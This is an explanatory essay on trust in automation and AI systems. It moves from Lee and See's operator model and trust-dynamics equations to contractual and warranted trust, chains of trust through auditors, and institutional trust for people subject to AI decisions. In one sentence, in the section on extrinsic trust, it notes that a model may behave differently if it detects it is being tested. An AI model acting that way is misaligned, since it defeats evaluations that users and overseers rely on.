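# Trust in automation when institutions, not users, understand the system

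## Lee and See's model of an operator's trust

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It covers how people trust a machine that does part of a job, and why that trust so often doesn't match what the machine can do. The research began in control rooms and cockpits, where an operator can run a process by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the 1980s, when experimenters found people following computer advice that was clearly wrong. Researchers also found problems with too little trust, linking several accidents to operators who had disbelieved their control systems.

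Much of the later work starts from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in the journal *Human Factors*. Lee and See, engineers at the University of Iowa, combined experiments on operators with findings on trust between people and between organizations, from romantic partners to multinational firms. Their model describes how one person comes to trust an automated system and when that trust is appropriate. They define automation as any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process.

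The operator in Lee and See's model sits in front of the machine and can watch it work. A passenger in a driverless car or a patient whose scan an algorithm reads can do little of this, and depends instead on what a manufacturer, an auditor or a regulator knows. It is far from clear whether the model also covers these people, and answering that requires some understanding of how it works.

Lee and See's model addresses the practical problem that people rely on automation when they shouldn't, which is misuse, and reject it when it would help, which is disuse. Lee and See take both terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a case of misuse. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators refused to work with the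 automatic controllers and the mills lost much of the benefit.

### From belief to reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be another human or a machine that acts on the person's behalf. Vulnerability is necessary because someone who doesn't depend on a machine, such as a pump, has no reason to trust or distrust it.

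Earlier writers disagreed over whether trust is a belief, an attitude, an intention or a kind of behaviour. The review resolves this with a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which each of these leads to the next. An operator sees and hears things about a pump controller and forms beliefs, for instance that it has held the flow steady all week. These beliefs lead to an attitude, which is trust. Trust then combines with the operator's workload, the risk they perceive and their confidence in their own manual skill to produce an intention to switch the controller on. Only the final step, switching it on, is reliance, and the operator may run out of time before taking it.

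Lee and See's model separates trust from reliance. This matters because the number of people who use a system is poor evidence of how many trust it. A pilot may trust the autopilot but be too busy to engage it, while a clerk may rely on software they distrust because the office has nothing else.

Lee and See also describe three ways people process information about a machine. In the analytic process, people reason about it, weighing likely gains and losses. In the analogical process, they judge by category, treating this controller like others of its kind, or this engineer like other engineers. In the affective process, they react emotionally when the machine meets or breaks their expectations. Lee and See think feeling has the greatest influence and doubt that operators do much conscious calculation. Institutions enter the model through the analogical process.

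### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the basis of trust into performance, process and purpose, a division Lee had made with Neville Moray in 1992. Performance is what the automation does, both its record and its present operation. Process is how it works, including whether its algorithms suit the situation and whether the operator can follow them. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. An operator might trust a pump controller because of that week of steady flow (performance), because they know that it compares the measured flow with the set flow and corrects the difference (process), or because the manual explains that its makers designed it for this kind of plant (purpose).

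Purpose is the basis of trust that is hardest to apply to a machine. Between people it covers loyalty and goodwill, and a pump has neither. Lee and See argue that automation embodies its designers' intentions, so trusting its purpose means indirectly trusting them. Even in the control room, then, part of the operator's trust depends on other people's assurances, passed on through documents and training.

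People infer one of the three bases from another. An operator who sees steady performance may infer that the mechanism is sound, and from this that the design intent is sensible. Someone who knows what the designers wanted can also guess at the mechanism, then estimate how the machine will perform. Trust falls when an inference conflicts with what the operator observes, or when the bases conflict with one another. Lee and See give the example of a manager whose stated intentions and conduct diverge, which damages trust particularly badly. They also report that trust tends to be volatile when it has a single basis, but can survive a shock when it has several.

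Which basis of trust comes first is less settled. Bonnie Muir argued that trust in machines grows as trust between partners does, from predictability through dependability to faith. Her experiments with Moray found the reverse, with faith important early on. Lee and See's explanation is that the operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they had seen it perform. But when undergraduates later went through much the same procedure, dependability predicted their overall trust throughout. Lee and See's more cautious claim, that the order depends on the information available, is easier to reconcile with this result than any fixed sequence is.

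Recent evidence gives moderate support to the idea that people's trust divides into the model's three bases. Chancey and colleagues built a questionnaire in 2017 to match them, and the answers of 129 undergraduates in four flight-simulator experiments separated into performance, process and purpose. In one of those experiments, a heavier workload lowered the students' ratings of performance and process but not of purpose. However, all four experiments used the same sort of imperfect alarm system and students from a single university. The widely used questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 correlated only weakly with the newer one, and its items on distrust predicted none of the three bases. Two studies of "trust in automation" may therefore have measured rather different things.

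### When trust fits the machine

In Lee and See's model, an operator's trust is appropriate when it matches what the automation can do. They break this match down into calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely trust corresponds to capability. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capability and tends to lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and tends to lead to disuse. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Trust has functional specificity when it tracks particular parts or modes of a system, and temporal specificity when it tracks changes over time.

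A made-up plant shows how these can differ. Its pump controller works correctly in 95 trials out of 100 and its heater controller in 65, an average of 80. Suppose we can measure operators' trust on the same scale.

| Trust in pump controller (true value 95) | Trust in heater controller (true value 65) | How well trust fits |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | Right on average, with no functional specificity: distrust of the pump controller by 15 points, overtrust of the heater controller by 15 |
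| 82 | 78 | Poor resolution: a gap of 30 points in capability shrinks to 4 points of trust |
| 100 | 70 | Good resolution and functional specificity, but overtrust of both by 5 points |
| 95 | 65 | A full match |

If the pump controller's capability drops to 60 whenever the crew cleans the line, an operator whose trust falls during those hours and recovers afterward has high temporal specificity. An operator whose trust stays at 95 overtrusts the controller by 35 points during every cleaning, even if their long-run estimate is accurate.

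In practice, studies don't measure trust and capability on a common scale. Mehrotra and colleagues found that research since Lee and See has no agreed definition of appropriate trust and often confuses it with appropriate reliance. Trust can also match capability by luck, so later writers ask for warranted trust, which is trust caused by the system's trustworthiness.

### The loop between use and trust

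The match between an operator's trust and the automation's capabilities comes mostly from use. When operators switch the automation on, they see how it behaves, which changes their beliefs about it and so their trust. That trust then affects whether they leave the automation on, which determines what they can see next.

A loop like this can amplify small differences in initial trust. An operator who is slightly sceptical at first may never engage the controller, learn nothing about it and stay sceptical, while a colleague who is slightly more willing uses it, sees it work and comes to trust it a great deal. Lee and See offer this as one reason why people differ so much in their trust of the same machine. Operators also monitor automation less once they trust it, so their trust can keep growing while occasional faults go unnoticed.

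Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned the loop into equations. Leaving out random noise, trust on trial $n$ is a blend of earlier trust and present belief about what the automation can do:

$$T(n) = (1-s)\,T(n-1) + s\,B(n)$$

The parameter $s$ sets how quickly trust changes, and a smaller $s$ means more inertia. When the operator can observe the automation, the belief $B$ moves towards the automation's true capability, and a clearer display makes it move faster. When the operator can't observe the automation, $B$ drifts back towards its initial value. The operator switches to manual control when trust falls below self-confidence by more than a threshold, and returns to automatic control only when trust exceeds self-confidence by the same threshold.

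An example with invented numbers illustrates the consequence. Initial belief and trust are 0.8, self-confidence is a constant 0.7, the threshold is 0.15, $s$ is 0.5, and the operator has a perfectly clear display. While the controller is running, a fault cuts its capability to 0.4. Trust falls to 0.6 and then to 0.5, which is 0.2 below self-confidence and past the threshold, so the operator takes over by hand. A technician then repairs the controller, raising its capability to 0.9. If the display shows the controller's condition even while it is off, trust climbs through 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85 to about 0.88, and the operator switches back on that fourth trial. If the display shows the controller's condition only while it is running, belief drifts back towards its initial value of 0.8. That is only 0.1 above self-confidence, short of the threshold, so the operator continues by hand indefinitely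 even though the controller's capability is now 0.9.

Gao and Lee compared their model with the behaviour of 24 people running a simulated juice plant, who tended to spend either all or none of a trial in automatic control. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in reliance across four conditions. They chose some parameter values to fit the same data, so the result shows that the model can describe such behaviour but is weaker evidence that the model can predict it. The distinction between automation that people can judge from outside and automation they can judge only by using it doesn't depend on the fit.

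### The pasteurisation-plant experiments

The figures for how fast trust changes come from Lee and Moray's experiments with an earlier simulation of such a plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) summarises the design of the 1992 experiment. Participants operated two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. They completed 10 training trials and then 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, the experimenters introduced a fault that made a pump respond inaccurately. The faults had four average sizes, from 15 to 35 per cent.

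Trust crept upwards while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings:

$$\begin{aligned}T_t = {} & 0.570\,T_{t-1} - 0.740\,F_t + 0.740(0.400)\,F_{t-1} \\ & + 0.062\,P_t - 0.062(0.210)\,P_{t-1}\end{aligned}$$

Here $T$ is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, $F$ is the size of the fault, coded from 1 to 4, and $P$ is the performance of the whole plant as a percentage of the best possible. The first term represents inertia, with 57 per cent of any trust gained or lost carrying over to the next trial.

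If a fault of the largest size occurs for a single trial and performance is held constant, trust falls by about 3 points at once. Over the next three trials, it is still 0.5, 0.3 and then 0.2 points below where it would have been without the fault. If the fault persists, trust keeps sinking, to 3.0, 3.5 and then 3.8 points below its starting level, towards a floor about 4.1 points down. Actual losses would be larger, because faults also hurt performance. People's trust also departs from the equation. Lee and See report that trust starts to recover under a lasting fault once operators understand it and learn to work around it, and that a small unpredictable fault does more harm than a large constant one. They also note that trust didn't recover fully when reliability improved, perhaps because the operators had switched to manual control by then and could no longer see the automation at work.

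A fault in one controller didn't lower trust in other, independent controllers, so trust can be functionally specific when people see the parts separately. When participants rated the three bases of trust on separate scales, the plant's performance explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the other two, while the mere presence of a fault affected the process ratings most.

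*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) points out that the wording of the experimenters' instructions may have led participants to tie their trust to performance. The instructions, which the paper quotes, asked participants to assess the plant's performance by its predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and the amount of trust they had in it.

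Lee and Moray's 1994 paper connected operators' trust ratings to their use of automation. The work began in Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which reported four experiments on the plant. In the second, Lee modelled how much operators used the three automatic controllers. Trust and self-confidence, together with each person's standing bias for or against automation, accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance. The third experiment repeated the result under different faults, and the fourth found that operators checked on automation more often when they distrusted it. Trust alone does not explain the high percentages, because use in this model also depends on previous use, as Gao and Lee note, and operators who tend to keep doing what they did before are easy to predict.

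The trust people learn from observing automation also depends on how its successes and failures affect them, not only on its accuracy. Yang and colleagues had 75 people pick out pictures they had seen before, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. A failure lowered trust more when the person's final answer turned out wrong, and a success raised it more when their own first answer had been wrong. Participants learned within moments whether their final answer was correct. Few people who depend on automated systems outside a laboratory get such quick and reliable feedback.

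### Where institutions enter

Lee and See's model covers institutions more than its control-room origins suggest. An operator may trust the engineer who designed the plant without ever having met them. Lee and See, following Roderick Kramer, attribute this trust to the education and regulation that come with the engineer's role. Reputation and gossip also allow trust to form without direct contact.

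Gossip can affect how people respond to warnings even when it is inaccurate. People tend to respond more slowly as false alarms accumulate, but Bliss, Dunn and Fuller found that gossip understating how often false alarms occurred counteracted the slowing. This effect may be welcome in a control room, but it came from a false belief, and hearsay does not in itself tie trust to what a system can do.

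Trust can also come from formal rules. Lee and See borrow Sim Sitkin and Nancy Roth's distinction between institutional trust, which depends on contracts, legal procedures and formal rules, and interpersonal trust, which depends on shared values. Regulation and legal recourse make trusting easier because they constrain the trustee and give the trustor a remedy. Later writers developed this idea into a full theory, but the 2004 review covers it in a few paragraphs and devotes much of that space to warnings. Rules raise people's expectations during normal operation and can do harm in abnormal situations. When a trustee has violated someone's basic values, a legalistic repair doesn't work and may make matters worse.

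Trust based on category has a similar weakness. Someone who trusts a person for their role, or a machine for its type, has assurances that hold in normal cases, but an abnormal case or a mistaken classification can make that trust collapse suddenly. In an experiment by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan, people dealt with each other under binding contracts, and their trust declined substantially when the contracts were removed. A natural reading is that the participants had attributed their partner's good behaviour to the contract and so had learned little about the partner. The experiment studied dealings between people, and Lee and See claim only that similar effects may occur with automation.

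In Lee and See's model, organisational structure and culture are part of the context in which a person forms beliefs, and reputation, gossip and rules are ways those beliefs reach the person. But the test of whether trust is appropriate still compares one person's trust with the capability of one system. Suppose an inspector passes a defective controller and an operator trusts it because it passed. By this test the operator overtrusts the controller, which is true, but the inspector made the mistake. The model has no measure of how well the inspector's judgement fits the machine, or how well the operator's trust fits the inspector. Lee and See come close to this problem with "meta trust", one person's trust that other people's trust in the automation is appropriate. However, they had in mind operators who share a control room, and they left the idea to future research.

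Lee later moved the model towards relationships. In *Trusting Automation* (2021), Erin Chiou and Lee argued that researchers, by focusing on calibration, had neglected how people and increasingly capable automation influence each other over a series of interactions. They proposed that designers support a continuing process of trusting, in which the automation responds to the people it works with. This account is considerably broader, but it still centres on the relationship between people and the automation they work with.

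Five elements of the operator model can also apply to settings where the trustor cannot examine the system, and each then raises a question that the pump operator never had to face.

- The trustor's vulnerability: what the person stands to lose, and whether they had any say in being exposed.
- The three bases of trust: who holds the information about performance, process and purpose, and how much of it reaches the trustor.
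- The fit between trust and capability: whose trust has to be calibrated, and to the capability of what.
- Feedback from use: whether the people who rely on the system can see its faults, and how soon.
- The decision to rely: who makes it, and whether the person affected can refuse.

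## Contractual trust between a person and an AI system

The operator model cannot connect a person's trust in a machine to somebody else's judgement of it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to do so, although it was written for the narrower purpose of clarifying what researchers mean when they claim that explaining an AI system's reasoning increases people's trust in it. The paper defines trust as the belief that the system will keep to a particular contract, and counts that trust as warranted when it is caused by the system's real ability to keep the contract. Someone who has never tested a system can therefore have warranted trust in it because an expert has tested it, provided that the expert's verdict would have been different if the system had been worse.

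### Reliance on a commitment

The idea of a contract comes from philosophers who write about trust between people and usually distinguish trust from reliance. *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (Hawley, 2017) follows the philosopher Annette Baier in linking trust to the possibility of betrayal. In its example, campers rely on a tent to keep them dry. If the tent leaks, they have no reason to resent it, though they might resent the person who promised to mend it.

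The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that Katherine Hawley used commitment to distinguish trust from mere reliance, rejecting the many accounts in which trusting someone means depending on their goodwill. In her 2014 account, you trust someone to do something when you believe they have a commitment to do it and you rely on them to meet it. You distrust them when you believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. Commitments can be unspoken, trivial or simply part of a job. Where there is no commitment, neither trust nor distrust makes sense. For example, Hawley relies on the noise of children in a school yard to remind her to take lunch, but a headteacher who keeps them indoors one day hasn't let her down, because the headteacher has no commitment to remind her.

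Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, accepts most of Hawley's account but gives a counterexample to her definition of distrust. Ethel needs someone to water her plants. Alice, who is dependable, promises to do it. Ethel gives the job to Alistair instead, because he has had personal problems and she thinks getting out of the house would do him good. By Hawley's definition Ethel distrusts Alice, which is plainly wrong. Tallant proposes that distrust requires doubting that the person can be relied on, and that you can trust someone without relying on them if you believe you could rely on them when needed. Lee and See's model also allows for trust without reliance.

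Tallant uses "contractual trust" to mean trusting someone to do a given thing, as opposed to trusting them in general. Jacovi and colleagues borrowed the phrase and applied it to machines.

### The definitions

Their theory involves a person $H$, an AI model $M$ and a contract $C$. The contract is any behaviour, stated or implied, that $H$ expects of $M$, such as reaching a certain accuracy, keeping data private or treating racial groups alike.

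- $M$ is trustworthy to $C$ if it is capable of maintaining $C$.
- $H$ trusts $M$ to $C$ if $H$ believes $M$ to be trustworthy to $C$ and accepts being vulnerable to what $M$ does.
- This trust is warranted if $M$'s trustworthiness caused it. That holds if someone could, in theory, alter $M$'s ability to maintain $C$ and $H$'s trust would change as a result.

Distrust, like trust, can be warranted or unwarranted. It is warranted when $M$'s inability to keep the contract causes it. Jacovi and colleagues regard warranted distrust as useful because it lets people work with an imperfect model.

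Jacovi and colleagues insist on naming the contract because "trusting the model" is otherwise too vague to assess. Suppose a hypothetical model that predicts whether borrowers will repay is right for 90 per cent of salaried applicants and 10 per cent of the self-employed, and that the two groups are equally large. Its overall accuracy is 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss, which gives no reason to trust it. But a loan officer who learns the accuracy for each group can have warranted trust in the predictions for salaried applicants and warranted distrust of the rest. The model is no more accurate, but the officer now knows where its errors are. In the terms of the operator model, the officer's trust has gained functional specificity. Contracts depend on context in the same way. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who was sure that his word processor would handle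 a simple document and equally sure that it would crash on a long one.

As in Lee and See's definition, $H$ must be vulnerable. $H$ must also regard some outcome as bad, and as possible but not certain. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score risks the borrower defaulting. The applicant risks being denied a loan they deserve, but Jacovi and colleagues count the applicant as a trustor only if they can choose whether to use the model. Many people scored by such models have no choice, so the theory is of little use to them.

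Requiring vulnerability also rules out much research. Asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task doesn't measure trust, because they aren't harmed if the model is wrong. Jacovi and colleagues sorted the seven datasets in ERASER, a benchmark for research on explaining language-processing models, by how much effort the task would take a person and whether a mistake could do harm. Only two or three were suitable for studying trust.

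### Where warranted trust comes from

Intrinsic trust comes from $M$'s reasoning. $H$ has to understand how $M$ actually reaches its decisions, and that process has to match $H$'s idea of sound reasoning about the task. Patients may think better of a doctor who cites respected studies, even if they couldn't follow the studies. Someone who thinks the number of commas in a text is irrelevant to its topic may trust a text classifier more after learning that it ignores them. But seeing the reasoning doesn't help a person who has no idea what good reasoning would look like. For example, a layperson can easily read a small decision tree but can't tell whether its questions are the right ones for diagnosing a rare disease.

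Extrinsic trust comes from evidence about $M$'s behaviour, including other people's assessments of it. Similarly, a patient may trust a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses, or a degree from a medical school known for hard examinations.

Intrinsic trust corresponds roughly to process in the operator model, and extrinsic trust to performance, but purpose has no counterpart. Jacovi and colleagues hold that an AI system has no intentions, and that the developer's intentions matter only through the contracts the model can keep. When people trust a model because they trust the company that built it, Jacovi and colleagues classify this as trust between people by proxy. They leave this kind of trust to future work and say the question of whether it is warranted is ill-defined.

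Extrinsic trust in a model $M$ is trust in an evaluation of it, so it depends on the evaluation as well as on the model. $M$ should pass only if it can maintain the contract $C$. This requires the evaluation to use cases that resemble those the person $H$ will later bring. $M$ must also behave the same way on both, which it may not do if it detects signs that it is being tested.

Nadia, a hypothetical user, has a phone app that examines photographs of moles and advises her whether to see a doctor. The contract she cares about is that the app flags at least 95 of every 100 melanomas. Jacovi and colleagues describe three ways she might come to trust it.

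- **Expert proxy.** A dermatologist or an auditor examines the app, and Nadia goes by the verdict. The expert needn't trust the app, because its mistakes don't endanger the expert. A teacher can mark a pupil's work without depending on it.
- **Deployment data.** The developer keeps records of how the app performs in use. These are the most realistic cases available, but nobody controls which ones turn up, and the right answers may be missing. The developer learns of a missed melanoma only if a doctor later finds it and reports it.
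- **Test sets.** Testers run the app on photographs with known diagnoses. The photographs are less realistic, but testers can choose them to check one contract, for instance by including enough pictures of dark skin to see whether the app works equally well on it.

Data from either source must be correctly labelled and reasonably current, and the measure must reflect what the contract requires. Fairness is difficult because it has several formal measures, and no model can satisfy all of them.

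For someone in Nadia's position, all three routes amount to trusting an expert. She can't judge whether ten thousand photographs were representative, so to accept a test result she has to trust the people who ran the test or someone who checked their work.

Jacovi and colleagues take the trustor to be an individual person, though they think parts of their work would also apply to organisations. They treat what makes an expert trustworthy as a question about trust between people, and they don't extend their definition of warrant to people. They argue that a person may be able and willing to keep a promise and still fail, perhaps because of a cold, whereas an AI system has well-defined capabilities and no real intent. This description of AI systems is easier to accept for a mole classifier than for a general-purpose chatbot. Nadia's trust may therefore depend on an auditor, but the theory doesn't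 cover how auditors work, who pays them or who checks them.

### A chain through an auditor

Suppose that Nadia trusts the app because it has an auditor's certificate. An update then makes the app worse, and it now flags only 80 of every 100 melanomas. The auditor notices with probability 0.7. Having noticed, the auditor withdraws the certificate with probability 0.8, since the developer may dispute the finding or promise a repair. If the auditor does withdraw it, Nadia hears the news with probability 0.5. Her trust responds to the decline with probability

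$$0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.28$$

| What happens after the update | Probability | Nadia's trust |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor misses the decline | 0.30 | Unchanged |
| The auditor notices but leaves the certificate in place | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | Unchanged |
| The auditor withdraws the certificate, but Nadia doesn't hear | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.28 | Unchanged |
| The auditor withdraws the certificate and Nadia hears | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.28 | Falls |

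Nadia's trust is warranted under the definition, which requires only that a change in the app's ability could change her trust, even though 72 times out of 100 it wouldn't. Her trust would still be warranted if the probability of a response were 1 per cent, or if the news took a year to reach her. It is unwarranted only if some link is completely broken. For example, if the auditor never tests the app on dark skin, the first probability is zero for the contract that the app works equally well on all skin. A user who takes the certificate to cover that contract then has unwarranted trust, however good the other links are.

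Jacovi and colleagues also propose a way to measure warranted trust, which gives a less favorable result. An experimenter measures people's trust, changes the model's actual trustworthiness (for example, by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right), and measures their trust again. The size of the change indicates the level of warranted trust. Suppose the app's users rate their trust at 80 out of 100, and those who hear about the certificate lower their rating to 10. Averaged over many declines like this one, trust falls by 0.28 × 70, or about 20 points. It would fall by 70 if users always heard the news.

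So warrant is defined as all or nothing but measured by degree. Jacovi and colleagues recognize part of this problem, conceding that trust varies by degree, but they argue that classifying it as warranted or unwarranted is enough when we consider one contract at a time. Nadia's case involves only one contract, and this classification still leaves out most of what matters about it.

The average drop of 20 points is misleading because all the app's users depend on the same auditor and so make their mistakes together, unlike operators who each watch their own pump, who tend to make them separately. In any one decline, there is a 44 per cent chance that the auditor misses it or leaves the certificate in place, and then nobody's trust changes. Otherwise, about half the users hear that the certificate has been withdrawn. An experimenter who ran the procedure once would therefore find either no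 warranted trust or an average drop of 35 points.

In this example, publicity limits the figure most. An auditor who caught every decline would raise it from 28 to 40 per cent, while getting the news to nine in ten users would raise it to about 50 per cent.

Running the whole procedure on a real cancer-screening app would be unethical, since it would mean secretly making the app worse. The links are easier to test one at a time. A researcher could submit a faulty copy to the auditor, or wait until the auditor had actually withdrawn a certificate and ask users whether they had heard about it. Jacovi and colleagues call the methods for checking whether trust is warranted underdeveloped. They cite an experiment by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust.

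Even a perfect chain wouldn't determine how much Nadia should trust the app. Ferrario and Loi (2022) point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that a causal link between trustworthiness and trust doesn't justify any particular level of trust. If Nadia heard the news and her trust slipped from 80 to 78, her trust would be warranted but still much too high. Their example is a physician who stops checking an AI system's results because a new version displays summary statistics about its training data. Jacovi and colleagues treat warranted trust as much the same as calibrated trust in Lee and See's sense, but trust can respond to capability without matching it.

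### Commitments and machines

Anyone who accepts Hawley's account of trust will object that an app can't commit itself to anything. Jacovi and colleagues require only that a trustworthy model be capable of keeping the contract, but a good tent is capable of keeping out the rain without having committed itself to doing so. On this view, Nadia relies on her app, and it is a mistake to call her attitude trust.

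Jacovi and colleagues answer that people attribute intentions to AI systems but not to stools, and can therefore feel betrayed by AI systems. That may explain why the attitude feels like trust, but Nadia's mistaken belief that the app has made her a promise would not create one. Jacovi and colleagues' choice of the word "contract" offers a better answer. They favour it partly because it implies an obligation on the developer, which is a real commitment that a company can keep or break. But their theory leaves out the developer, so the party that made the commitment is not the one that $H$ trusts.

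It may not matter much whether we call Nadia's attitude trust or reliance. Hawley came to doubt that the distinction was worth keeping even for groups such as companies and public bodies. She compares a group's official statement to a reading from a complex machine. We can hold the machine's designers, operators and maintainers responsible for the reading's accuracy without supposing that any of them personally vouches for it. If the reading is wrong, we can resent whoever was at fault without knowing who they are, just as we resent whoever painted graffiti on the front door. We can also require public institutions to be reliable in whatever ways matter to us, which we can't require of other individuals.

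Hawley offers this conclusion tentatively, and Bennett (2023) disputes it in *Trusting groups*, arguing that trusting a group differs from relying on it. But if Hawley is right about groups, the objection to contractual trust is much weaker. Nadia doesn't need a promise from the app as long as it is reliable and someone is accountable when it isn't.

### Trust as not monitoring

Ferrario and Loi argue that to trust a system is to rely on it with little or no checking, a view they call trust as anti-monitoring. They consider trust complete, or "paradigmatic", when a person believes the system is trustworthy and therefore doesn't monitor it.

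They illustrate this with physicians who use a diagnostic AI system. One has used it enough to learn where it goes wrong, and has therefore stopped checking it. This is paradigmatic trust, and it is well founded. A colleague who also thinks well of the system but still checks its results has only "reflective" trust. An enthusiast who doesn't check because the interface is easy to use has "simple" trust. A newcomer who has never used the system and checks everything has hardly any trust in it.

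This challenges Jacovi and colleagues, because the zealous physician seems to satisfy their definition. Their partial answer is that $H$ must accept vulnerability, and a physician who verifies every result before acting on it has accepted very little. Still, Ferrario and Loi's account has an advantage, because researchers can observe monitoring but have to infer beliefs.

Their account fits Nadia badly, though. She doesn't monitor the app because she can't. Ferrario and Loi discuss a physician who has good reason to believe that an AI system is reliable, and who wants to supervise it but isn't free to. They deny that this physician has warranted paradigmatic trust, since the belief isn't why the physician doesn't monitor the system. By that reasoning, many people who depend on systems they can't examine, but would check if they could, don't fully trust those systems, however sound their beliefs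 about them.

In such cases, it is better to ask who does the monitoring. Ferrario and Loi suggest that a patient usually trusts a pair, the AI system together with the physician who uses it. In their example, a dermatologist and an AI system disagree about a skin lesion. Overruling the system is risky because it is more accurate on average than physicians with the dermatologist's level of experience. But an explanation highlighting the parts of the image behind the system's prediction shows that they are far from the lesion, which gives the dermatologist a good reason to ignore the system this time. The patient can trust the pair partly because the physician checks the system's predictions rather than fully trusting them.

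Nadia's auditor could fill the physician's role. If the auditor checks the app thoroughly, it is more reasonable for Nadia not to check it herself. Ferrario and Loi suggest that new institutions might audit pairs of AI systems and users, but they question whether such controls are compatible with a high level of public trust. They also cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill's warning that trying to rebuild trust through ever tighter control can damage it, because control expresses a lack of trust. This worry seems less serious when the person who trusts is not the one who controls, since an auditor who refuses to take the developer's word is more useful to Nadia than one who accepts it.

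### Trust that is right by luck

Nadia's neighbour Paul trusts the same app because it looks professional. As long as the app works, he does exactly as well as she does. Jacovi and colleagues accept this. Paul's trust isn't betrayed, but it is unwarranted, because the app could get worse without looking any different. A rich developer can often afford both a good model and a handsome interface, so an app's looks may be some guide to its quality even though they don't depend on it. Looks can also mislead. Jacovi and colleagues cite work by Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

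They conclude that trust is ethically desirable only if it is warranted. Ferrario and Loi find this too extreme, because unwarranted trust may sometimes benefit everyone concerned. Mehrotra and colleagues also allow that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. They add that contractual trust doesn't imply appropriate trust, since a person's beliefs about a system may be unrelated to how trustworthy it is.

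Jacovi and colleagues defend their view by arguing that lucky trust depends on things like the interface, which may be missing or misleading in another situation. This is true, but how much it favours Nadia depends on her auditor. After the bad update, Paul cannot learn about the problem from the app's appearance, and Nadia has a 28 per cent chance of learning about it from the certificate, so there is a 72 per cent chance that both remain mistaken.

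### A system's trustworthiness profile

Broad trust in a system involves many contracts. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, calls the set of contracts a system must keep its "trustworthiness profile". In Ferrario's theory, two AI systems are the same system at a given time if they have the same technical function, the same profile and the same level of trustworthiness.

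The level at time $t$ is a number, $\tau(t)$. In a toy case where the only contract is to keep accuracy above 90 per cent, Ferrario sets it as follows:

$$\tau(t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if accuracy is at least } 0.9\\ 0.5 & \text{if accuracy is at least } 0.7 \text{ but below } 0.9\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The level tends to drop as the world changes and the training data go out of date, until the developer retrains the model. A scale like this has poor resolution, in the operator model's sense. If accuracy falls from 91 to 89 per cent, the level halves, but a fall from 89 to 71 per cent leaves it unchanged. Ferrario means the scale only as an illustration, but a certificate that a product either has or lacks has even poorer resolution.

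The theory implies that a system whose level drops ceases to exist as that system, which is hard to believe of an app that has lost two points of accuracy. The idea is more sensible as a rule for deciding what a certificate covers. In one of Ferrario's examples, two hospitals buy copies of a tool that detects small bone fractures in X-rays. One hospital retrains its copy often, on varied and carefully chosen data. The other retrains its copy rarely and without proper checks, and that copy falls behind. An audit of the first hospital's copy should then not reassure patients at the second. Similarly, a certificate issued in March is weak evidence about a model that the developer retrained in June.

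Combining contracts into a single level also loses information. Ferrario imagines two parcel-sorting machines that may differ in accuracy, reliability and safety but have the same overall level, so they are identical under the theory. A worker standing beside one of them would want to know how safe it is, and couldn't work that out from the overall level.

The system's designers usually write the contracts in a profile, but users have expectations of their own. Jacovi and colleagues advise developers to make their contracts explicit so that users don't assume one that the developer never meant to keep. Nadia may assume that the app deletes her photographs. If that isn't in the profile, the auditor has no reason to check whether it does, and she could go on believing it for as long as she has the app.

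## Public trust in AI as an institution

Nadia chose her app and knows when she is using it. People who apply for a loan, a job or a welfare payment often face an AI system that somebody else chose, and they may never learn that it assessed them. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that these people can't come to trust each such system separately. In their view, people can instead trust or distrust the wider arrangement of laws, regulators and auditors that determines which systems may operate, which they call "AI-as-an-institution". They think the public distrusts AI because much of this arrangement didn't exist when they wrote.

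### Users and subjects

Knowles and Richards use "the public" to mean ordinary people without much technical knowledge, whom most research on trust in AI leaves out. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) sorted the literature by who does the trusting and found that it is mostly about users, who knowingly work with a system. The paper distinguishes users from subjects, who are affected by a system's recommendations, and from controllers, who develop, buy, assess or regulate it. Lee and See's operator is a user who can refuse to switch on a good automated system, whereas a subject usually has no way to switch the system off.

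Leila, a hypothetical applicant, is subject to an AI system because her bank uses a model to score her loan application, then refuses her the loan. Many theories describe trust as a progression from belief to decision to action, but Leila cannot complete any of these stages. Knowles and Richards examine one such theory, by Ehsan Toreini and colleagues, which starts from the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity.

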